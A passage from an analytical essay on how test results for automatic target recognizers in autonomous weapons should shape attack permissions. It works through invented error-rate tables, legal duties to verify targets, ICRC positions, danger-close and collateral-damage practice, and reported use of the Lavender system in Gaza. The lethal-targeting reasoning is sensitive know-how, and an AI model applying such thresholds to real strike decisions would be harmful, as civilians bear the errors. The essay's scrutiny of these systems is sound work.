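This sliding standard is close to the loss rule. A greater military advantage makes a missed target worse and lowers L, while more people at risk from a mistake raise L. Schmitt and Schauss describe which way the required certainty should move, and the formula can be used to calculate how far, once someone has put weights on the two losses. They can hold their view without accepting the formula, and a lawyer might reasonably object that the formula makes the weights look more exact than they are.

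Others think that no percentage can capture the judgment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, holds that deciding whether a person or object is a lawful target involves context and values that cannot be reduced to a formula. Expert manuals also set no threshold, and one calls the required level of doubt "unsettled". Sari agrees that searching for a fixed threshold is misconceived.

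In support of this view, much of what a commander knows comes without an error rate, such as an informer's report, a convoy's odd route or the absence of children in a street. An officer who combines such evidence into "87%" has made up the number, and may then trust it more than the evidence deserves. Publishing a minimum can also lead staff officers to look for assumptions that put each attack just above it.

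These objections are weaker for a recognizer, because its declarations have measured error rates and somebody has already chosen a number for its threshold. If the order leaves out the percentages, they still affect the attack, but the commander hasn't seen them. Sari's own account of software supports this point. According to Sari, a system that holds fire when its confidence in a match is below a set level gives effect to the presumption in cases of doubt. The remaining issue is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level.

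A commander who wants 95.2% certainty should apply that level to the probability that a declaration is right, not to the software's confidence score. In the Air Force experiment, that score stayed high while the recognizer was mostly wrong.

A sliding standard is also harder for a drone to apply than for a human gunner. The gunner can become more cautious when a battle turns into a pursuit and the remaining tanks matter less. A drone with a threshold set at launch will keep applying the same L as the battle changes, unless someone can update it or call the drone back.

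### Checking the recognizer as part of checking the target

Sari divides the duty to verify targets under Article 57 of the Protocol into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that this particular object is the one the weapon will strike. Reading a test report is a way of assessing reliability. The US manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of target information first among its feasible precautions. A staff that accepts declarations in cell D without looking up the 10% error rate has therefore skipped part of its legal duty to verify targets, as well as a statistical check.

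Responsibility for deciding how much certainty an attack requires may extend below the commander. The British manual assigns the duty to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. On that reading, an officer who sets the recognizer's threshold for a mission probably shares that duty.

Sari emphasizes that the duty applies to the specific object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class doesn't satisfy it if the object in the picture may be a lorry. This exposes a flaw in the loss rule. If the valley held 30 tanks for every civilian vehicle, the odds that any given vehicle was a tank would already be above 20, and the rule would allow the drone to attack every vehicle without observing it first.

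Dragomir Milošević, a general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo, used similar reasoning when he tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones they hit. International appeal judges rejected it, holding that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case. A staff can use the base rate to interpret the recognizer's declaration, but must still examine the vehicle.

How well a sensor can examine an object depends on what it detects. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It compares radar emissions with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and the emission is what makes the object a target. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, learns to recognise targets by their appearance. Appearance substitutes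 for the facts that matter legally, so the reliability of a match depends on how closely appearance corresponds to those facts.

The invented recognizer has the same weakness as the SPICE-250. A burnt-out tank with a family sheltering behind it still looks like a tank, and a test that used only working tanks wouldn't measure how often the recognizer mistakes wrecks for working tanks.

The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when verification has to happen. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people can't hand legal judgments to a machine. Before activating a weapon, commanders would therefore have to assess every strike it could make across the whole area and time it is active. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target at that point, because no specific target exists yet. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous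 weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

Sari's objection refutes the claim that machines may not do any part of verification. It is a much weaker argument against the practical limits the ICRC wants, such as short missions, small areas and places without civilians. If the force can keep civilian vehicles out of the valley, the expected number of attacks on them is zero, whatever the false declaration rate. The ICRC notes that most autonomous weapons in use today operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and that almost all of these weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene.

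### Comparisons with human error

People often argue that a recognizer need only make fewer mistakes than humans do. Jensen (2020) makes a legal version of this argument in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. Jensen argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to perform it. In future, machines may perform it as well as people or better. If that is right, insisting on human judgment could lead to more civilian deaths.

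Testing the argument requires human error rates in the same conditions. Imagine that the testers showed the images of civilian vehicles from the invented test to trained operators:

| Test cell (invented data) | Recognizer's false declaration rate | Operators' false declaration rate |
|---|---|---|
| A: short range, open ground | 0.5% | 1% |
| B: short range, clutter | 2% | 2% |
| C: long range, open ground | 2% | 3% |
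| D: long range, clutter | 10% | 4% |
| Average with the test's mix of vehicles | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Average with the valley's mix of vehicles | 5.85% | 3.1% |

The recognizer makes fewer mistakes than the operators on the test range, but almost twice as many in the valley. The force could do better than either alone by using the recognizer in cells A, B and C and leaving cell D to the operators, which would give an error rate of 2.85% in the valley. The comparison should also include detection rates, since an operator who never declares a tank makes no false declarations.

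Testing people and software on the same images can also understate how well people perform. In an operation, an operator might follow a truck for ten minutes, see it stop at a market, and ask a nearby patrol about it, while the recognizer may have two seconds and a single view. A fair test compares the recognizer with the whole procedure it would replace, including the time and information people would really have. On some nights, a tired operator will have a poor picture and thirty seconds to decide, and the recognizer may well be the safer choice.

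The published comparison of Project Maven with human analysts doesn't settle the matter, because it contains no false declaration rate for either.

A recognizer that makes fewer errors per vehicle than human operators can still cause more wrong attacks if it checks more vehicles. Suppose operators have time to check 50 civilian vehicles a day in cell A, while the recognizer checks 1,000. With a 1% error rate, the operators would cause one wrong attack every two days, but the recognizer would cause five a day even with a 0.5% error rate. If the force would have left the other 950 vehicles alone, the human baseline for them is zero attacks, which the recognizer can't improve on.

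Attackers must do everything feasible to verify each target, so even a real improvement in average accuracy doesn't fully satisfy their duty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of both military and humanitarian needs. If an operator is free to look at one doubtful target and would probably see that it is a truck, attackers can't justify skipping that check because the recognizer does better than operators over a year. Sari reaches much the same conclusion, that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires their involvement, all else being equal.

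Averages have some legal weight because the duty concerns effort, not results. A wrong attack after proper precautions isn't necessarily a breach. Sari would accept full delegation to the system where waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, so long as the system can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. If a force has a recognizer that would catch many of its gunners' mistakes with little added burden, leaving it switched off may also breach the duty to do everything feasible.

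### Attacks on people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks autonomous weapons shouldn't target people, however accurate they become. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars, warships and tanks, which are what the hypothetical recognizer looks for.

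A tank remains a military object when it is parked, but the Red Cross paper points out that a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. A recognizer could correctly identify the bus after the troops have left, and attacking it would still be unlawful. If the staff extend the order from tanks to "vehicles carrying troops", the false declaration rate no longer measures the mistake they should worry about, which is attacking a correctly identified vehicle that has no troops in it.

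The difficulty is greater with people because their legal status can change in seconds. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is protected from that moment. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of killing civilians, the wounded or fighters who are surrendering.

Better software may not help. Suppose a recognizer detects people carrying rifles and never makes a mistake. Of 100 armed people in an area, 90 are enemy fighters, and the other ten are herders guarding livestock, local policemen, or fighters on their way to surrender with their rifles still slung. Every rifle the recognizer declares is real, but only 90% of the people carrying them are lawful targets. With L at 20, the force may not attack, and no improvement in detecting rifles will change that.

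The Red Cross has two further arguments that don't depend on accuracy. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. A lower error rate would make the weapons more attractive to police, armed groups and criminals alike. In August 2026 the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general also called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). That month Al-Monitor (2026) cited experts who said nobody had yet confirmed a case of fully autonomous weapons directly targeting people.

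Opponents of a ban reply that the argument from surrender is about today's technology. Sari cites Diego Mauri, another legal scholar, who thinks objections based on the difficulty of judging status prove too much and that progress in machine learning may make them obsolete. Developers could train a recognizer to detect raised hands and stretchers, and testers could stage surrenders with actors at different ranges and in different light. Human soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender, especially at night. According to Jensen, the British government argued in 2019 that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing law was inadequate. Weapons that couldn't meet existing legal standards would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

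The reply is a good answer to the claim that no test could ever measure these risks, but it doesn't show that any recognizer has passed such a test. Anyone drafting a permission to attack people would need error rates for surrendering fighters, wounded fighters and armed civilians in the conditions of the operation, and the tank test provides none of these rates. The reply also doesn't address the arguments about policing and proliferation, though these are better reasons for governments to agree on a ban than for a commander to reject a particular order.

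The many governments that want binding rules may not all support this particular ban. Brazil, Austria and New Zealand were among seven countries that proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Before the final talks, the ICRC complained that the draft text didn't ban targeting people and no longer limited autonomous weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature.

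On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. Anews reported that experts would recommend whether to make it legally binding. The agreement doesn't itself restrict any weapon, as NetNewsLedger noted, so existing law still applies.

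## Writing a yes-or-no permission

The staff could finish their work on the valley with an invented order of one sentence:

> Until 18:00 on Thursday, drones may attack any vehicle north of the river that the recognizer declares to be a tank.

The order specifies a place, a time limit and a target, but no error rate, so it is a yes-or-no permission. It applies equally in cell A (short range, open ground) and cell D (long range, clutter), although the false declaration rate is 0.5% in A and 10% in D. Commanders routinely sign orders like this, and many do so for good reasons rather than because they don't understand statistics.

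### Why commanders want short orders

In July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide whether an aircraft approaching his cruiser was an Iranian fighter. He fired, but it was an airliner, and 290 people died. Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, a paper for the US Air War College, notes that witnesses disagreed about whether the aircraft had been descending, although the ship's combat system had recorded a steady climb. The crew made this mistake with the correct figure available, and a table of error rates would have given them more to read in the time they had.

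Soldiers also have to learn their orders in advance. Mark Martins, then a US Army lawyer, argued in a 1994 article, *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces: A Matter of Training, Not Lawyering*, that forces wrote rules of engagement like legislation and then expected frightened people to interpret them. He proposed a few standing rules that soldiers would practise until following them became a habit. Such writers worried about cases like Beirut, where in 1983 US Marines carried one card of rules for guarding the embassy and another for other duties. After a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at their barracks, the official inquiry, the Long Commission, concluded that the two sets of rules had contributed to a mindset that left the Marines less ready for such an attack.

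A drone crew, an artillery battery and an allied brigade may all have to apply the same order. They can all understand "declared tanks north of the river" in the same way, but they may disagree about what counts as clutter, especially if one of them translated the order.

A yes-or-no permission also makes responsibility easier to trace. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), describes rules as a way of allocating power. A vague instruction leaves the decision to whoever interprets it, while a precise one keeps it with the author. Trsek wants the commander to keep the decision for autonomous weapons by setting the level of confidence that a target must reach, and to answer for errors at that level. Trsek thinks it absurd to blame a fighter pilot for a wrong identification beyond visual range, where the pilot has only electronic data. But the argument depends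 on the commander knowing what the level means. A general who approves attacks on all declared tanks without having seen the 10% for cell D is clearly responsible, but hasn't really made the decision.

A short order also tells the enemy less if it is captured. If a card forbids attacks beyond 2 km in clutter, enemy tank crews who learn of it will know where they won't be attacked. This is a good reason to keep test results off a card that thousands of people carry. It is a weaker reason to permit attacks in cell D, because that would put civilians at risk to keep the restriction secret. The staff could load the restriction into the drone's software instead, although the enemy may still learn it by capturing a drone or noticing where the drones never fire.

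In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, whose content is decided when somebody applies them. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write but less to follow, so they are worth the effort when the same question comes up often. A drone that checks 1,000 vehicles a day raises the same question 1,000 times, so it makes sense for the staff to think hard about it once.

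Kaplow's argument supports deciding before the flight what a declaration may lead to, but he separates this from keeping the rule simple. A rule can be as complicated as a tax code, so the decision could still differ between cells. Software can apply a long list of conditions to every vehicle with very little computation, and Trsek counts not forgetting a step as an advantage of machines. But the people who write the list, load it and watch over the drone need to understand it, which is still a reason to keep it short.

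### What one answer loses in principle

Schauer admits that every rule gets some cases wrong. A restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy diners also turns away the quiet dog. How much error an order produces this way depends on which cases it treats alike.

Suppose the invented drone observes 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles in cell A, and the same numbers in cell D. In A the recognizer makes 90 right declarations and 5 wrong ones. In D it makes 60 right and 100 wrong. The commander counts a wrong attack as four times as bad as a missed tank (L = 4), so a declaration must be at least 80% likely to be right. With the harm from one missed tank as the unit, and leaving out tanks that the recognizer never declared, the choices compare as follows:

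| Order (invented data) | Loss in cell A | Loss in cell D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack all declared tanks | 5 × 4 = 20 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 420 |
| Attack none | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Attack in A, hold in D | 20 | 60 | 80 |

An order that doesn't distinguish the cells can do no better than 150. Using the cell brings the loss down to 80.

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. One report is a garbling of another if a clerk could produce it from the other without knowing the truth, for example by crossing out the cell and leaving only "tank". Blackwell showed that a decision-maker who uses information ideally never does worse with the original than with the garbled version, whatever the losses and the base rate. This is because anyone who holds the full report can cross out the cell and do whatever they would have done with the short one. The harder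 half of the proof shows that if neither report is a garbling of the other, some decision-makers will be better off with one and some with the other.

Crossing out the cell doesn't matter when both cells call for the same answer. In this example, they do when L is below 0.6, because even the declarations in D then justify an attack, and when L is above 18, because even those in A then don't. For any value in between, a single answer is wrong in one of the cells. A drafter can check an order by asking, for each cell it covers, whether the commander would give the same answer if the order covered only that cell.

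Weather forecasters have worked on the same problem for decades. In their cost-loss model, a fruit grower can pay to heat an orchard overnight or risk losing the crop to frost. If heating costs $1,000 and frost would destroy $10,000 of fruit, the grower should heat when the chance of frost is above 10%. A neighbour with the same crop whose heating costs $5,000 should heat only when the chance is above 50%. On a night with a 30% chance, one should heat and the other shouldn't, so a forecast of only "frost" or "no frost" will mislead one of them. In 1977 the American meteorologist Allan Murphy found that reliable probability forecasts serve growers at least as well as yes-or-no forecasts, whatever the growers' costs. "Reliable" means that, for example, frost occurs on 30% of the nights with a 30% forecast. The guarantee doesn't hold for unreliable probabilities, and those from the Air Force's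 overconfident experimental recognizer were clearly unreliable.

A force can find itself in the forecaster's position. Suppose that declarations are 90% likely to be right on two invented missions. On one, tanks are about to reach a friendly column, so L is 4 and the commander needs 80% certainty. On the other, tanks are sitting in a distant depot where the force could strike them next week, so L is 99 and the commander needs 99%. The harm from a wrong attack is the same on both, so it can serve as the unit. A missed tank then counts as a quarter on the first mission and 1/99 on the second. Each mission produces 100 declarations, 90 of them right:

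| Order (invented data) | Tanks near the column | Tanks in the depot | Both missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hold | 22.5 | 0.9 | 23.4 |
| Attack near the column, hold at the depot | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |

If the single answer is "attack", the force hits ten civilian vehicles to destroy tanks it could have attacked later. If the answer is "hold", it lets 90 tanks reach the column. Either choice roughly doubles the total loss, and a better recognizer would remove the conflict only if its declarations were at least 99% likely to be right.

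Writing a yes-or-no order for each of the two missions works as long as the missions stay separate. But standing rules of engagement apply to every mission until somebody amends them, and a drone can leave the column and reach the depot on the same afternoon.

Blackwell's decision-maker reads every report correctly, at no cost, and faces no opponent who reacts to what the report contains. Real operators may misjudge the range or fail to notice a wall. In the example with cells A and D, suppose that they mistake one cell for the other in a share e of cases. The loss from the order that distinguishes the cells is then

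> 80 + (410 × e)

This reaches 150 when e is about 17%. If operators confuse the cells more often than one time in six, the force does better with a flat ban on attacks. The case for simple orders therefore rests on the limits of real people and organisations, such as fatigue, poor training, mistranslation and captured papers. Those limits vary, so a staff that cites them for leaving out the cells should have some idea how often its operators would get the cell wrong.

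### Places where one answer is enough

Choosing carefully where to use a weapon can remove most of the conflict between cells. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. The mine listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilians at that depth and friendly crews knew where the minefields were, so one yes covered everything the mine was likely to meet.

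On land this is harder. American developers built a small search munition called LOCAAS to hunt for missile launchers over an area of up to 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). It passed its tests, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over large areas or long searches. The invented valley illustrates this risk. At four civilian vehicles per square kilometre, an area that size would hold 640 of them, and the invented recognizer would wrongly declare about three even if the conditions of cell A applied everywhere.

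The drafter of the valley order could apply the same reasoning and allow attacks only in a stretch of open desert that the drones will watch at close range. The order would still be a single sentence with one answer, and almost every vehicle it covered would be in cell A.

### Danger close

Armed forces have long turned tables of probabilities into simple limits that people can use under fire. For air strikes near friendly troops, American manuals give the distance for each weapon at which a soldier has a 0.1% chance of being incapacitated. A strike closer than that is "danger close". The pilot may still attack, but only if the ground commander accepts the risk, normally by giving his or her initials over the radio.

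The line doesn't show how steeply risk rises closer to the target. For the common 500-pound bomb, an older published table put the 0.1% distance at about 425 metres and the 10% distance at about 250. A unit that moves from the first distance to the second multiplies its risk by a hundred, but the label stays the same. The line also doesn't account for the number of soldiers. A platoon of 30 at the 0.1% distance should expect one casualty in about 33 strikes, and a lone observer one in 1,000. The tables assume a standard posture and standard clothing, so they don't fit soldiers who are standing up or in a trench.

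The danger-close safeguard is a good one because the person who accepts the risk can see the ground, knows how badly the unit needs the strike and commands the soldiers who may die. A staff that cites danger close as a model for a recognizer's permission should note that the truck drivers in the valley, who are at risk from false declarations, have nobody in that position to accept the risk for them.

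### Collateral damage levels

American planners estimate harm to civilians near a target in five levels. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2009 instruction, they start with a quick check for civilian buildings within a cautious distance of the target. If there are none, the estimate is low and the analysis can stop. Otherwise analysts consider the choice of weapon, then details such as the fuze and the direction of attack. At level five, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy such buildings by day and by night. The higher the level or the estimate, the more senior the person who must approve the strike.

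An approver may see the result only as a level and the word "low", without the probabilities of injury or the assumptions about walls and average occupancy in the tables behind it. According to the instruction, the method also doesn't account for weapons that malfunction or for people who happen to pass by, such as drivers on a road.

For someone who works with a recognizer, the largest omission in the collateral damage method is the risk of misidentifying the target. The method counts the civilians around the target and assumes that the target itself has been identified correctly. If the recognizer declares a bus on an empty road to be a tank, the estimate will be low even with forty people on the bus. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties attributed to US forces. A low collateral damage level therefore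 can't substitute for a low false declaration rate, and a permission that mentions only the level doesn't cover the risk of misidentification.

The remaining check is review by a senior official, which can become routine. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The requirement may still have discouraged commanders from proposing other strikes, which this count would not include.

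### Two identifications before a long shot

In the 1991 Gulf War, fighter pilots could fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see. According to histories of the air war, a coalition rule required them to have two independent indications that the aircraft was hostile before firing. These could include the aircraft's failure to reply properly to a coded radio request for identification, a radar return typical of an Iraqi type of engine, or a report from an airborne control aircraft that had tracked the contact since take-off.

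The rule suited a war in which most aircraft in the sky were friendly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 friendly aircraft for every enemy one, and that each method labels 95% of enemies and 2% of friends hostile. With one method, only 32% of "hostile" labels are right. If two independent methods must both label an aircraft hostile, 96% are right, but about 10% of enemy aircraft escape identification instead of 5%. Pilots whose aircraft lacked the right equipment had to wait for the control aircraft and sometimes lost the shot. Coalition pilots shot down no friendly aircraft in that war.

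A pilot who follows the rule needs neither the error rate of each method nor the proportion of friendly aircraft. The rule can reasonably omit them if the methods fail independently. Trsek describes a case where they did not. Over northern Iraq in 1994, two American F-15s intercepted and shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters had sent the wrong identification code. A more secure type of reply got through once, then failed on later attempts. The lead pilot flew past to look and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. In Trsek's reconstruction, that mistake satisfied three conditions at once: no friendly aircraft, an enemy present, and a flight inside the no-fly zone.

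A drafter who borrows the "two identifications" rule for the invented drone has to name the acceptable pairs, such as a declaration plus a report from a patrol. The rule would be attractive because it is short enough for any operator to remember, but two passes by drones with the same software shouldn't count as two identifications.

### Lavender

The best-known account of a force turning an accuracy figure into a general permission to attack concerns Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described software that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of armed groups, including their communications, and looked for others like them.

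Lavender therefore ranked people from data and didn't recognize objects in images. The introduction to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, says that Lavender also detects vehicles and other objects, but the two researchers describe a score for each person. Lavender's figures don't measure how often a camera system mistakes a truck for a tank, but the step from test to permission is comparable.

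According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then approved general use of its lists. Until then, Abraham writes, Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool. Afterwards, officers could treat its output as an order, without looking at the intelligence behind it. One officer, called B. in the article, spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

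The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm for each one.

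Published evidence narrows some of the disagreement. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that rates people by their suspected links to militant groups. The organisation believes that the tool was Lavender or used the same technology. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer also said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, while people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim that no system is used to predict who is a militant. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

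The claims about the sample check, the general approval and the 20 seconds rest on the officers' testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that outsiders can't fully judge such claims without access to the military's systems. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the error figure. Human Rights Watch couldn't document when and where the army used the tools.

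If the officers' account is accurate, the sample check was useful because it measured the probability that a declaration is correct, which most test reports don't include. The sample was also reasonably large. With 270 correct out of 300, for instance, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 86% to 93%.

However, the figure applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. told Abraham that they were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and that on days without enough they attacked at a lower threshold. He said the number of people marked changed all the time and peaked at 37,000. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds another 10,000, of whom only 60% are militants. The list's accuracy falls to 75%, and the number of people on it who aren't militants rises from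 1,000 to 5,000. An approval of the system that didn't specify a threshold would still cover everyone on the longer list.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, and a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they could have counted a wrongly marked civil defence worker as correct. The article doesn't say what evidence they used. If they used the same phone data that produced the rating, they would have tended to repeat the software's mistakes.

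Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would justify an attack only if killing the wrong person counted less than nine times as heavily as leaving a militant alone. Several of the officers said most of the people on the list were junior, and one was surprised to be bombing houses to kill soldiers who mattered so little to the fighting. Attacking a less important target requires more certainty, but by the officers' account, the army reserved careful checks for senior commanders. Skipping those checks for junior targets saves analysts' time where missing a target matters least, but mistakes in those attacks are also the hardest to justify.

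The remaining identity check could catch a wrongly marked person only if that person was a woman. B. said a common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son or older brother. That relative would pass the check because he was male.

B. nevertheless defended the method, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He may well be right about the soldier, and an army with soldiers in that state has good reason to take some decisions away from individuals. But that is a reason to keep to the threshold the staff had tested, not to lower it on a day when targets ran short, because the people who decided to lower it were also under pressure.

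## Writing conditional and graded permissions

The staff could put more of the test report into the one-sentence order for the invented valley. They could list the conditions in which drones may attack, or add a third outcome besides attacking and holding fire. They could also set a minimum score, cap the expected number of wrong attacks, or make the permission expire. An order can combine several of these, but each one adds to what the people in the field must do.

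### Listed conditions

An order that allows attacks only in cells A and C, the two on open ground, might read:

> Until 18:00 on Thursday, drones may attack a vehicle that the recognizer declares to be a tank if it is north of the river, it is within 4 km, and no trees, walls or other vehicles are within 20 metres of it. Otherwise, they must hold fire.

The operator sees no percentages, because the staff have already used the error rates to choose the conditions. To judge the choice, they can apply their earlier estimates of where the valley's civilian vehicles and tanks are. For 1,000 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks, the orders compare as follows:

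| Order (invented data) | Wrong attacks | Right attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack any declared tank | 58.5 | 13.2 |
| Attack in A and C only | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Attack in A only | 0.5 | 3.6 |

The conditions prevent 54 wrong attacks but also nearly three quarters of the right ones. Permission to attack in C adds four wrong attacks and no right ones, because there are no tanks there. Even in A, the valley has 25 civilian vehicles per tank, well above the limit of nine for a commander who considers a wrong attack 20 times as bad as a missed tank (L = 20). The order would therefore also need a condition on traffic, such as a curfew that keeps about two thirds of civilian vehicles off the open road.

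The last sentence of the order, "in any other case, hold fire", does not rule out every attack in untested conditions. Nobody tested the recognizer in snow, but a tank on open ground at 1 km on a snowy day still meets every listed condition. The drafter has to list what stayed the same throughout the test as well as what the testers varied. For the invented test, that means requiring no snow, the same thermal camera and the same software version.

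A longer list of conditions is harder to check. If an order has five conditions and an operator has an independent 95% chance of judging each one correctly, the operator will judge all five correctly only 77% of the time. Some conditions are impossible to check in combat. A gunner can't measure 20 metres on a shaking thermal image, and nobody watching from the air can see whether a family is behind a wall.

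The best answer to this objection is to move the checking to a time when somebody can do it. The staff can check a place on a map before the launch, and the drone can measure range and read a clock in flight. Instead of asking the operator to judge clutter, they could draw a line around a plain where earlier footage shows 95% of vehicles standing clear of trees and walls. At short range, the false declaration rate inside the line would be

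> (0.95 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 2%) = 0.575%

That is barely worse than the 0.5% a perfect check would give. But drones must ignore tanks on open ground outside the line, and enemy crews may learn where that line is. If no map line, clock or instrument can substitute for a condition, that condition shouldn't be the only thing that makes an attack acceptable.

### A drone that marked targets near bystanders

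In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) derived a condition of this kind from a test result. With funding from DARPA, they built a framework for scoring autonomous systems against ethical principles. They tried it on a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were in the area and how close they were.

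The drone classified enemies and civilians well and usually completed its mission. However, it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations. The researchers concluded that it should not be deployed in areas where civilian bystanders are likely.

A confusion matrix would not have revealed this problem, because the drone could generally recognize the bystanders. Diller and colleagues report that the drone needed a sufficient detection score, views from several angles and consistent labels over successive frames before engaging. They mention no condition about bystanders, so the failure may reflect a missing rule for engaging more than a difficult recognition task. Developers could add the rule, but the new version would need its own test before anyone removed the restriction.

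A staff could copy a cautious rule from the scoring method. Each test run has several sources of difficulty, such as fog, rain and altitude, and a success counts only as much as the easiest of them. A drone that finds a vehicle from high up in very light rain gets credit only for the difficulty of very light rain. This stops a developer from claiming that a test was hard just because one condition was.

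The method's score can also rise when a drone fails a check, so basing a permission on the score alone can reward failure. In the worked example, a drone first passes two checks with difficulties of 30 and 80, and its score is the lower of the two, 30. In the next run it fails the easier check. That check is left out of the score, which rises to 80, while a separate figure, the share of checks passed, falls from 100% to 50%.

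The study doesn't define "likely", so a drafter would have to decide whether one farmhouse in a square kilometre makes bystanders likely. The evidence comes from one simple search program run in simulation. Diller and colleagues add that simulation can't measure some things that matter, including whether a hardware kill switch works and how well the drone withstands physical tampering.

### Attack, refer or hold

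In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines for reading printed characters, showed when such a machine should reject a character instead of identifying it. If a wrong letter would cause serious problems and a clerk can easily check the page, the machine should reject any character whose identity is too uncertain. In a 1970 paper, Chow worked out how many errors a designer avoids for each extra rejection. The same reasoning gives a three-outcome permission when the two kinds of mistake cause different losses.

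Take L = 20, with the loss from missing a tank as the unit. Referring a declaration to a person also costs something, because it takes up the person's time and the tank may escape. Say that this costs 0.3 of a missed tank, and assume for now that the person always finds the truth. If p is the probability that the declaration is right, the expected losses are:

> attack: 20 × (1 − p)
>
> hold: p
>
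> refer: 0.3

Attacking beats referral when 20 × (1 − p) is below 0.3, which means p above 98.5%. Holding beats referral when p is below 30%. In between, the drone should refer. Three cases from the invented recognizer fall into the three bands:

| Case (invented data) | Declaration right | Loss if attack | Loss if hold | Loss if refer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A, 1 civilian vehicle per tank | 99.4% | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.3 | Attack |
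| Cell A, 50 per tank | 78% | 4.35 | 0.78 | 0.3 | Refer |
| Cell D, 50 per tank | 11% | 17.9 | 0.11 | 0.3 | Hold |

If the only options were to attack or hold fire, the drone would have to hold fire in the second case and let a tank go 78% of the time. If a person checks the target first, the drone can still attack most of those tanks without attacking the trucks.

In the first case, the best choice changes to referral if cell A's false declaration rate is at its upper limit of 1.8%, because the probability drops from 99.4% to 98.0%. A critic could object that a threshold of 98.5% is falsely precise, since nobody can know L, the referral cost or the traffic well enough to justify it.

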